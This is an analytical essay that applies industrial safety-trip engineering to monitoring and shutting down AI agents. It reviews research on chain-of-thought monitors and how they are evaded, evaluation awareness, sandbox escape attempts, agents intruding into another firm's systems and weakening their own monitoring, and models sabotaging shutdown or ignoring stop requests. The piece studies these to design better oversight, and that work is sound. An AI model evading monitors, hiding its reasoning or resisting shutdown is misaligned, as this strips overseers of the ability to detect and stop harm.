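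The running account is a good idea even without the forecast. A company could use it to cut off an agent's outside connections as soon as the agent reads a password. This trip would have a clear causal link and an easily understood setpoint, but it would also interrupt some legitimate work.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses the word "drift" in a different sense. Several models in its tests refused malicious requests in writing and later began to carry them out anyway, often starting with a mild step such as inspecting files. The paper attributes this to the surrounding program, which did not treat the refusal as final and so let the planning continue. This suggests using the written refusal as a trip condition, which would be unusually convenient because the model states that the request is unsafe before it acts, in words that simple software could detect.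 Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so tripping on every refusal would sometimes stop good work, but only work the agent had just declined to do.

### What the agent writes down

Besides refusals, a monitor can read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning most advanced models write out before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that this text gives AI safety an unusual opportunity, because a monitor can search it for the intent to misbehave. A plan to delete the backups might appear there many steps before the command. The paper also calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it in addition to other safety methods.

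OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitoring reasoning can also give early warning. OpenAI says that its reasoning monitor, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the company's agents broke into the systems of the AI firm Hugging Face in July 2026. Some agents have to write about attacks as part of their normal work, such as those that test a company's defences. But it would be very strange for an agent that clears out old files to write about hiding something from its supervisors.

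The weak point is the causal link between what a model writes and what it does. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve in one go, it has to use the text as working memory, so a harmful plan of that difficulty has to appear in the text too. Once the model can do the work without writing, the plan need not appear. AISI measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes at most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网.

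*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent estimate based on different tasks, gave a likely figure of 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. The monitoring of written reasoning lost much of its range when one new model came out, whereas a fouled valve slows over years. Skill at silent mathematics may not carry over to silent planning, but deciding to delete some backups takes far less than 40 minutes of thought.

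AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions.

An earlier OpenAI study found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and that they got worse with more training after the initial stage and with more time to think. OpenAI called this good news for monitoring, but later evidence is less encouraging. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two abilities that could make reasoning harder to monitor, which were solving problems without writing out the reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains.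 Models got better at solving problems without writing as the underlying model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to its architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, could increase control over written reasoning, and so could training on text written by other models.

Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. This is worrying because the causes are mostly things that developers do to make models more useful. A company can replace a drifting transmitter, but it would be reluctant to give up a better model for a more readable one. The two abilities are imperfect proxies, however. A model that could keep a plan out of its reasoning might still write it down, just as people who can do sums in their heads often use paper.

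OpenAI's documentation for Astra supports both points. OpenAI found that the model could evade monitors of its reasoning in tests, most of which instructed it to do so. It also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and then an OpenAI employee, wrote that monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reported. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical essay, predicts that within a year monitoring reasoning will very likely be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

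Even reasoning that a model writes out in full can mislead a monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they might install. In simulated repeats of the test, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

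A monitor searching that reasoning for an intention to hurt someone would have found a statement that there was nobody to hurt. The lamp at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way, because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. A better trip condition might have been an unsupported claim that the agent's surroundings were simulated. A monitor could check whether an agent that makes this claim has any evidence for it, but the monitor would have to judge the facts as well as read the text.

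Developers can at least measure the decline. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a metric and a set of evaluations for tracking how well monitoring works from one model to the next. In May 2026, the AISI report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor and colleagues had reported that some of the properties oversight depends on had weakened faster than AISI anticipated.

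### What goes on inside the model

If the text no longer shows the plan, a developer can try to measure the computation that produces the text. Each layer of a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model does things they have already labelled, such as giving honest and dishonest answers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. The probe then scores the activations in later runs, and a company could set a trip on that score. Researchers can also train a system to translate activations into ordinary sentences for a person or another model to examine.

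*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to account for every mechanism in a model, which proved difficult, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Translating activations into text is going better than the attempt at a complete account did, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so in terms of the pressure vessel they are closer to an additional alarm than to the trip.

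This caution makes sense because, although activations cause the model's behaviour, the link between a particular probe score and a particular hazard comes from labelled examples. Researchers have many examples of models lying when asked to, and very few of models planning real sabotage. A probe trained on the lying examples may respond weakly to sabotage, or respond to something else those examples shared, such as a mention of lying. The AP1000's neutron detectors had a related problem, since they measured the core's power only indirectly. Engineers could quantify the resulting error for the reactor, but nobody can yet do this for a probe aimed at sabotage.

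Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team also warned that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The difficult cases were large models acting as agents in complex environments, with long chains of thought, and these are the systems that anyone would want to be able to shut down.

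A developer can record the activations of its own model, but a business that rents the model over the internet usually receives only the output. A monitor that reads activations would therefore have to run at the developer, and someone would have to build a connection that carries its warnings to the customer in time to protect the file server and backups there.

| Variable | Causal link to a hazard | Can someone measure it? | Warning | Different from normal work? | Can the agent influence the reading? |
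|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and file changes | Direct, for deletion and tampering | Yes, exactly | One step, if the program waits | Often not | Yes, since it chooses the commands |
| Network traffic and use of keys | Direct, for leaks and break-ins | Yes, on separate equipment | From the first attempt | Yes, if the agent's permissions are narrow | Only a little, unless it can reach the records |
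| Computing and spending | Direct for runaway work, weak for most else | Yes, by the provider | Minutes or hours | Not if costs vary a lot | It chooses how much to use but can't alter the meter |
| Sequences of steps | Fair, for leaks that build up | Yes, by fixed rules | Mostly two to seven steps in simulated tests | Depends on the type of task | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Good while the model needs to write, and weakening | Yes, if the developer keeps the text | From one step to more than a day | Usually, though not in security work | Yes, and increasingly |
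| Internal activity | Close in principle, uncertain for any one score | Usually only by the developer | Possibly before any word or action | Not yet established | Probably less than its text |

### When measuring changes the reading

The last column of the table has no equivalent in a process plant, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being monitored. The pressure in a vessel doesn't depend on whether a transmitter is measuring it, so an engineer can test a trip and expect the steel and the gas to behave the same way when nobody is testing.

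Recent models consider whether they are being evaluated. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of the runs, according to 凤凰网, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Considering an evaluation doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had been told about a monitor, so the measurement itself changed.

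The value of constant monitoring depends on whether an agent's belief that it is being watched changes its behaviour or only the evidence of that behaviour. If the agent behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, a company can get the better behaviour by watching all the time and letting the agent know. Visible security cameras work partly on this principle. The effect is then mostly a problem for testers, who will overestimate how well the agent behaves where it expects no monitoring. If the agent behaves just as badly and only the evidence changes, constant monitoring doesn't help and may make people overconfident.

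Either effect makes a setpoint hard to justify. Suppose a company chose a setpoint of 0.9 because every harmful command in its tests scored at least 0.95. If the agent recognised the tests, those scores may not hold in ordinary use, where a harmful command might score 0.8, below the setpoint. To justify their margin, reactor engineers need a sample of errors from conditions like those in which the instrument will work. A company may not get such a sample from its tests, however many it runs.

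A worse possibility is that the instrument's failure isn't independent of the hazard it monitors. A blocked outlet doesn't usually make the transmitter fail too. But an agent that meant to do harm would have much more reason to make its readings look normal than one that didn't, so the instrument would be most likely to fail when someone needed it. The level gauge at Three Mile Island also failed when it was needed, but the cause was boiling water. Better training could have prepared the operators for that, whereas an agent might adapt to the training.

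Henry argues that measuring a model's internal activity may work even if the model behaves differently under observation, which would defeat a test of its behaviour. This is plausible, since the belief that someone is watching is presumably part of the model's computation, and a good enough probe might detect it. However, if developers rewarded a model for low probe scores during training, they might get a model with low scores and the same intentions. Henry also notes that the tools for interpreting a model's internal activity during an episode like the July 2026 intrusion are still at an early stage.

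The best reply to all this is that many failures involve no strategy. The model that set off AISI's security alert was trying to cheat on an impossible test, and it left a plain trace. The agents that leaked customer data in Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulations were doing what their users had asked. Even some agents at OpenAI that tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work said so openly in their reasoning, according to 凤凰网. Similarly, a high-pressure trip is useful even though a saboteur could disable it, because most pressure vessels aren't under attack. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

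The reply is right about the failures people have found, but people mostly find the ones that leave traces. AISI therefore treats its count of detected cheating as a lower bound. Monitorability is also declining, and AISI sees no indication that this will reverse by itself. A company could reasonably rely on these readings to catch a careless agent today and still choose not to rely on them against a capable agent that is trying to evade them.

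The distinction matters less for network traffic than for written reasoning. An agent can leave a plan out of its text, either deliberately or because it no longer needs to write the plan down, but it can't send a database to an outside server without anything crossing the network. If the company allows connections to only two addresses and records them on separate equipment, an attempt to connect anywhere else stands out in the records, whatever the agent intended. Harmful use of the two permitted addresses is harder to detect. If one of them is the company's email service, a message that persuades an employee to delete the backups would look like any other email in the network records.

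## When the shutdown fails to trip

Premise 4 requires the detector and the stop to work when needed. That is hard to know about a trip because it is idle almost all the time. Suppose the vessel's pressure transmitter sticks at 10 bar. The vessel normally runs at 10 bar, so nobody will notice the fault until the outlet blocks or somebody tests the transmitter. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, meaning a fault that would prevent the shutdown from working but shows no sign in normal running. (A signal that drops to zero is less worrying, since the logic solver can recognise an impossible reading.) A demand is an occasion that calls for the shutdown, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the shutdown doesn't act on it.

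### Hidden faults and the time between tests

Technicians find hidden faults with a proof test. They might apply a known pressure to the transmitter and check that the feed valve closes. Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and technicians test every T hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the transmitter has failed is close to zero. It then climbs steadily to about λT just before the next test, so its average is λT/2.

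*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university course slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses a failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The failure rate times the test interval, λT, is then about 0.0175, and the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0088. In a typical year the transmitter has no fault. It fails about once in 57 years, and the fault then goes undetected for about six months on average, until the next test. A plant with 25 such transmitters should expect to find a failed one roughly every two years.

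In theory, a second transmitter makes a failed trip much less likely. In one-out-of-two voting, either transmitter can trip the plant, so the trip fails only when both have failed. The chance of that at time t after a test is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. In two-out-of-three voting, two of the three transmitters must agree, so the trip fails when any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, which triples the average.

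| Arrangement | Trip fails when | Average probability of failure on demand | With λT = 0.0175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | It has failed | λT/2 | 0.0088 |
| One out of two | Both have failed | (λT)²/3 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | Any two have failed | (λT)² | 0.0003 |

Two-out-of-three voting buys an extra transmitter and misses more demands than one-out-of-two. Plants use it anyway because it produces far fewer false trips.

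The last column is too good to be true, because it assumes that the transmitters fail independently. They may share a clogged connection to the vessel, or a technician may miscalibrate both on the same afternoon. Engineers allow for common-cause failures by supposing that a fraction β of all dangerous failures disables every channel at once. This adds βλT/2, as though one more unreliable part stood between the transmitters and the valve. With β at 10%, the pair's average becomes:

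**((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.00008 + 0.00088 = 0.00096**

So the pair fails on about one demand in a thousand, not one in ten thousand, and common causes account for 91% of those failures. A third transmitter of the same kind, also able to trip the plant alone, would remove nearly all of the 0.00008 from independent failures but none of the 0.00088 from common causes. Reducing the total much further would require transmitters that are less alike, perhaps with different makes, separate connections and different maintenance staff.

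IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that rarely face a demand into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures at the worst end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

The single transmitter falls in the band for level 2, and the pair just makes level 3. But the levels apply to the whole function, whose probability of failure is roughly the sum of those for the sensor, logic solver and final device. If the feed valve were as unreliable as the single transmitter, their combined probability would be 0.0175, and the trip would drop to level 1. A low enough probability of failure also isn't sufficient to earn a level. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that each level also sets how rigorously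 engineers must develop the equipment.

The simplified formulas count hidden faults but leave out other factors, such as repair, that can matter more. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels with half the failure rate used above. Whenever either channel needs repair, the plant disconnects both for a month and keeps running. Hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the probability of failure on demand, while repairs contribute 0.00146, which is 57 times as much.

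Tests can also be incomplete. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls the failures that such a test misses "residual". A residual fault goes undetected in every yearly test, so its T is the time until somebody overhauls or replaces the equipment. If the test misses one fault in ten and the transmitter passes it every year for ten years before being replaced, the residual faults contribute 0.0088, which nearly doubles the transmitter's total.

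### Two safeguards at Buncefield

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two devices to keep Tank 912 from overflowing. A gauge showed the petrol level in the control room and fed three alarms. An independent high-level switch, set to trip above the alarm levels, was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines automatically. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, explains how both failed on the same night.

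Petrol began to flow into the tank at 6:50 p.m. on 10 December 2005. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling while the screen showed a constant level, so the reading never reached any of the alarm levels. The switch didn't respond either. At 5:37 petrol started spilling from vents in the roof, and its vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded just after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, probably because the industrial estate next door was nearly empty early on a Sunday.

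The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, but nobody properly identified the cause. To test the switch, technicians moved a lever that simulated a high level, and afterwards a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, so they left it off. After a test, the lever was either in a position that disabled the switch or free to fall into one.

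HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that a switch in this condition can appear to work normally when tested but be inoperative in use. Under the formula λT/2, more frequent testing makes a trip more reliable, but at Buncefield it would have given technicians more opportunities to disable the switch.

The gauge and the switch depended on the same people, though they shared no broken part. The same contractor supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's managers had no working record of the faults in either. Staff knew by early April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank until a new switch arrived in July. Each device's unreliability made the depot more dependent on the other, and no manager looked at the two together. An engineer who estimated β only from the ways that gauges and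 switches physically break would have missed these connections.

Later versions of the gauge system had a simple check that might have helped. They could raise an alarm when the measured level didn't agree with the filling data. The level can't stay flat while petrol pours in, so the check would have detected the failure.

### An attack on the safety controller

Nobody intended the safeguards at Buncefield to fail, but the Triton malware of 2017 was allegedly meant to cause a dangerous undetected failure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute and others designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally.

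The controller they attacked had built-in redundancy. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by an industrial security company, explains that three processors ran the same logic and voted on the result in every cycle. If one processor's result differed from the other two, the controller took that processor out of service. This is a good defence against a random error in one processor, but not against an attacker who replaces the logic. All three processors then run the replacement and produce matching results, so β is 100% for this cause of failure.

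A physical key on the controller could have prevented the change. The key blocks changes to the logic when it is set to "run", but the plant had left it in "program" while operating. Dragos also notes that many plants connect the safety controller to the same network as the ordinary control system, which saves wiring but gives an intruder a path from one to the other.

The malware shut the plant down twice because it caused a fault that the safety system could detect and trip on. Dragos had considered an unwanted shutdown more likely than physical damage in such attacks, since causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the particular plant. An attacker who already works inside the process wouldn't lack that knowledge.

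### Measuring how often a monitor misses

For an AI agent, a demand occurs when the agent starts to do something dangerous, and the monitor's miss rate corresponds to the probability of failure on demand. The monitor that missed 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts in AISI's weakest sandbox wouldn't reach level 1 on that scale. To run the equivalent of a proof test, the company plants a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, such as an order to delete a dummy copy of the backups, and checks that the monitor flags it and the agent stops.

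Planted cases can reveal two different faults. The first is that a monitor can break, much as a transmitter does. For example, a software update might cut it off from the agent's command log, and it would then report no danger because it receives no commands. (OpenAI's reasoning monitor wasn't running when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.) The formula λT/2 fits this kind of fault well. If the monitor breaks once a year on average, a weekly planted case keeps the average probability of failure at 0.0096, and a daily one lowers it to 0.0014. An automated test costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to test only once a year.

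However, a monitor that is running normally can still misjudge a command. To estimate how often, the company needs to test many different cases, not repeat one planted case every day. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the monitor passes all n tests, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

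About 30 tests without a miss are needed to support a miss rate of 0.1. A rate of 0.01 requires 300, and 0.001, the highest rate that level 3 allows, requires 3,000. If the monitor misses one case during testing, about 4,700 tests are needed to support a rate of 0.001.

Published tests of monitors are mostly far smaller. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports one arrangement that made no errors in 80 trials of each kind, and correctly adds that this supports only a claim of at least 95.5% accuracy. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor missed 2 of 38 violations, or 5%. That rate falls within level 1, but a sample this small is also consistent with a true miss rate of about 16%.

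Even a miss rate of 0.001 may be too high if demands arise often. Lundteigen and Rausand use the probability of failure on demand for functions that face less than one demand a year. If the vessel's outlet blocks once a decade and the trip fails one time in a thousand, the plant can expect a failure every 10,000 years. At the same miss rate, a company whose agents attempt something dangerous ten times a day would expect a failure every 100 days.

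### When two monitors miss the same thing

Two monitors that each miss 5% of dangerous commands would both miss only 0.25% of them if their misses were independent. If 10% of the misses have a shared cause, that rate rises to 0.7%. If half do, it rises to 2.6%, so adding the second monitor only about halves the miss rate.

Some evidence supports fears of the higher figures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as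 models improve. The two best models a company can buy may therefore share many blind spots, even if they come from rival firms.

These results don't give a value for β, because the 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The models were also answering exam questions, not watching for attempts to delete backups. A company can estimate its own β by running both monitors on the same planted cases and counting the ones both miss.

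Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. So a monitor closely related to the agent may accept the mistakes the agent is prone to make.

Monitors can also fail together because they all received the same poor instructions. In Xu's experiments, nine language models had to notice when an assistant had given a customer someone else's data. The easiest leaks were obvious mismatches, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, and a 20-line program caught every one. The models averaged 60.9%, where guessing scores 50%. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind of thing for the field, the average rose to 83.8%. None of the models was newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may well do better without that instruction. But the failure had little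 to do with ability, since the stronger models weren't clearly better than the weaker ones.

In the hardest cases, the leaked value looked just like the customer's own, and every model was guessing. Xu proves that no monitor could do better from that one exchange, because the exchange doesn't contain the answer. The score rose to 90% when the request was run again with the other customer's data altered and the models were told to compare the two responses. A second monitor is therefore most useful when it receives different information. One that reads a record of network traffic would add more than another company's model reading the same transcript.

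Xu had learned this from an early version of the test, which two leading models examined and certified as entirely sound. But the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Both models missed this bias, which a very simple statistical test exposed.

### Can a failure rate describe an AI monitor?

A safety engineer might object that these formulas don't apply to monitors, because they describe parts that fail at random, like a transmitter that occasionally sticks. A monitor's failures are mostly systematic. If it misses a command disguised in a certain way today, it will probably miss the same disguise tomorrow. A miss rate of 0.001 might then mean that the monitor always fails on one kind of command, which made up a thousandth of the tests. An agent that discovered this could use that kind of command every time, raising the miss rate to 100%.

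The miss rate depends on who is making the demand, so no single test result can be taken as the rate. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites tests in which leading models failed to recognise 12% of straightforward requests outside their permitted subject, and 71% of those that someone had reworded to get past them.

The best reply is that industry has the same problem and doesn't rely on a failure rate to solve it. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a systematic fault, and Triton was a deliberate attack. Some engineers do include such faults in the rate. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2009), for instance, describes a method that counts software and human failures along with technical ones. But the standards deal with systematic faults mainly by specifying how engineers must write, review and test the software, and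 how independent the reviewers must be from the developers.

Verifying that systems meet their safety requirements has worked remarkably well in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in this verification, and that the accidents came from wrong or incomplete requirements. They also warn against assuming that separately developed components fail independently. Adding a second, separately developed version of a component probably makes the system safer, but nobody can show by how much.

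The reply is right about industry, but it doesn't hold for the language-model monitor. The process works because engineers understand how the software does what it is supposed to do, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. They think testing such a system from the outside gives very low confidence. They suggest adding a guard, a component that checks the complicated one and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. For the agent that clears out old files, a guard might be a few lines of ordinary code that block any deletion in the backup folder, however the request is worded. The guard covers only the hazards that somebody thought to write a rule for, so the company would still want the monitor for the rest.

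A measured miss rate is still useful if the company treats it as a best case. A monitor that misses 5% of careless agents is unlikely to do better against an agent that has studied it.

### Does the agent stop when told?

Even a perfect monitor needs a final device to carry out the shutdown, such as a valve that closes in an industrial plant. For an AI agent, this device could be a message telling it to stop. The message is easy to send and lets the agent put its work in order first, but the shutdown then depends on the agent's willingness to obey.

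In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so even after explicit instructions not to interfere, and in the worst case the rate reached 97%. The rate varied widely with the wording of the instructions.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models in a different way. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop at various points and recorded what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8% of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another set and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The differences between models were much larger than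 that. These are the results for the set with the highest overall rate:

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
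| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The fake shutdown requests were in files and query results that the agent read during its task, and there was no signature to check. Models that readily obeyed real requests tended to obey fake ones too, which would let a stranger halt the agent. A signature check makes it easier to obey real requests without obeying fake ones, but some models confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway.

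The agents gave mostly mundane reasons for not stopping. Some thought the request looked suspicious, and others wanted to finish their work. Kimi K3, told to stop because it had nearly exhausted its budget, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An explanation like this may not be the real cause, but nothing in it suggests a desire to survive. The practical problem is the same whatever the cause. Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent kept working without refusing the request.

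Four of the models, including Fable 5, stopped every time in the developer sessions, in 3,000 tests each. By the 3/n rule, that is just enough to support a failure rate no higher than 0.1%. But the 3,000 tests came from only 50 sessions, and responses within a session may be correlated. In the worst case n is closer to 50, which can't support a rate below 6%. Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23% without the signature check, so a perfect score may reveal little about even slightly different conditions. The test also couldn't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to send the request. Nor does answering with the command to terminate show that a running process would have ended for good.

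Software can revoke an agent's credentials without the agent's agreement, just as a valve can cut off the feed to a reaction. But the software has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. The models that Schlatter and colleagues tested could reach the shutdown mechanism, and some of them altered it. The key on the Triton plant's controller is a good example of how to prevent this, though it blocks changes to the controller's program only when someone has turned it to the locked position.

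Asking the agent to stop before cutting it off can still be worthwhile, since an abrupt stop can leave a database half changed. The company could send the request, wait ten seconds and then cut the agent off whatever its response. The ten seconds count towards the response time, so if a hazard develops faster than that, the company has to cut the agent off immediately.

Many systems have no such device. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI incidents and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. When people had an opportunity to stop an agent but didn't, they mostly lacked the technical means.

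A shutdown control can appear in a system's design and still not work. The supervisors at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button on their screens that was meant to close the valves on all the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors didn't know this, and the contractor had never tested the button. A company that revokes a working agent's credentials once a month and checks that the agent stops would find a similar fault within weeks.

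## False trips and the cost of stopping

Premise 5 requires false trips to be rare enough, or minor enough in their effects, for people to leave the shutdown switched on. A false trip, which engineers call a spurious trip, is a shutdown that fires when no hazard is present. For example, a broken transmitter might read 20 bar when the vessel is at 10, causing the feed valve to close unnecessarily. Engineers call this fault a safe failure because it pushes the plant towards its safe state.

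The name "safe failure" may help explain why these failures get less attention than they deserve. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. But neither that standard nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for it, and engineers are often preoccupied with missed demands.

### What voting does to false trips

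Suppose each pressure transmitter has safe failures at a rate λs of 5×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 23 years. A plant with a single transmitter has false trips at that rate. With one-out-of-two voting, either transmitter can trip the plant alone, so the rate doubles to 2λs.

With two-out-of-three voting, a false trip takes two failures. One of the three transmitters fails first, which happens at a rate of 3λs. The plant keeps running, but there is now one false vote for a trip until technicians finish the repair, R hours later. The plant trips only if one of the other two transmitters also fails during those hours, which has a probability of about 2λsR. The false-trip rate is therefore:

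**3λs × 2λsR = 6λs²R**

With a 24-hour repair, this comes to 3.6×10⁻⁹ per hour, or one false trip in about 32,000 years. That figure is as unrealistic as the missed-demand figures were before they allowed for common causes. A surge in a shared power supply could push all three readings up together. If a fraction β of safe failures affects every transmitter at once, the rate becomes:

**6(1 − β)²λs²R + βλs**

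With β at 10%, the first term is 2.9×10⁻⁹ and the second is 5×10⁻⁷, so a false trip happens about once every 227 years. Common causes account for more than 99% of that rate. Ye notes that β for false trips may differ from β for missed demands, since the faults that make several transmitters read high at once may not be the ones that make several get stuck at once.

The next table compares both kinds of failure. The missed-demand figures use the same dangerous failure rate, yearly test and 10% common-cause share as before.

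| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | One false trip every |
|---|---|---|
| One transmitter | 0.0088 | 23 years |
| One out of two | 0.00096 | 11 years |
| Two out of two | 0.0175 | 228 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0011 | 227 years |

Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false trips but misses twice as many demands as a single transmitter. Two-out-of-three voting gets almost the best figure in both columns, which is why it became common. It needs one more transmitter than a pair, but Cenosco's software handbook, *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, notes that sensors are relatively cheap to add. The calculator treats the extra hardware as an investment, justified if its return on capital exceeds 15%.

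Valves are harder to arrange this way. In Ye's example, three transmitters vote two out of three, but the pipeline has only two shutdown valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so either can also stop it by closing needlessly. A spring also closes a valve when its power or air supply fails, so losing either supply stops the flow even when there is no emergency. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* calls this a side-effect of fail-safe design.

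A large plant might have 200 trips. If each used a single transmitter and tripped falsely once in 23 years, the plant would have about nine false shutdowns a year from its sensors alone. It would have about 18 with one-out-of-two pairs, and fewer than one with two-out-of-three voting.

### Why a false trip is dangerous

Each of those shutdowns is followed by a restart. Amoco found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal running, and the Texas City explosion happened during a startup. A false trip therefore exposes a plant that was in no danger to the higher risk of a startup. Ye adds that the extra work of investigating and restarting gives people more chances to make a mistake.

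Ye's other safety concern is that operators stop trusting a trip that keeps firing for no reason, and then bypass it. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon is a well-known example, although the usual account is partly wrong. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. That July, the rig's chief electrician testified that its fire and gas alarm system had been set to "inhibited" for a year, according to PBS. The rig's owner, Transocean, disputed this. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report that found no inhibited gas detectors except those being serviced.

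The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) supports a narrower claim. The crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel but made no sound. The general alarm to the whole crew was separate and had never been automatic, so someone in a control room had to set it off. Several gas alarms reached the bridge that night, so the inhibited detectors can't explain why nobody there shut down the engines.

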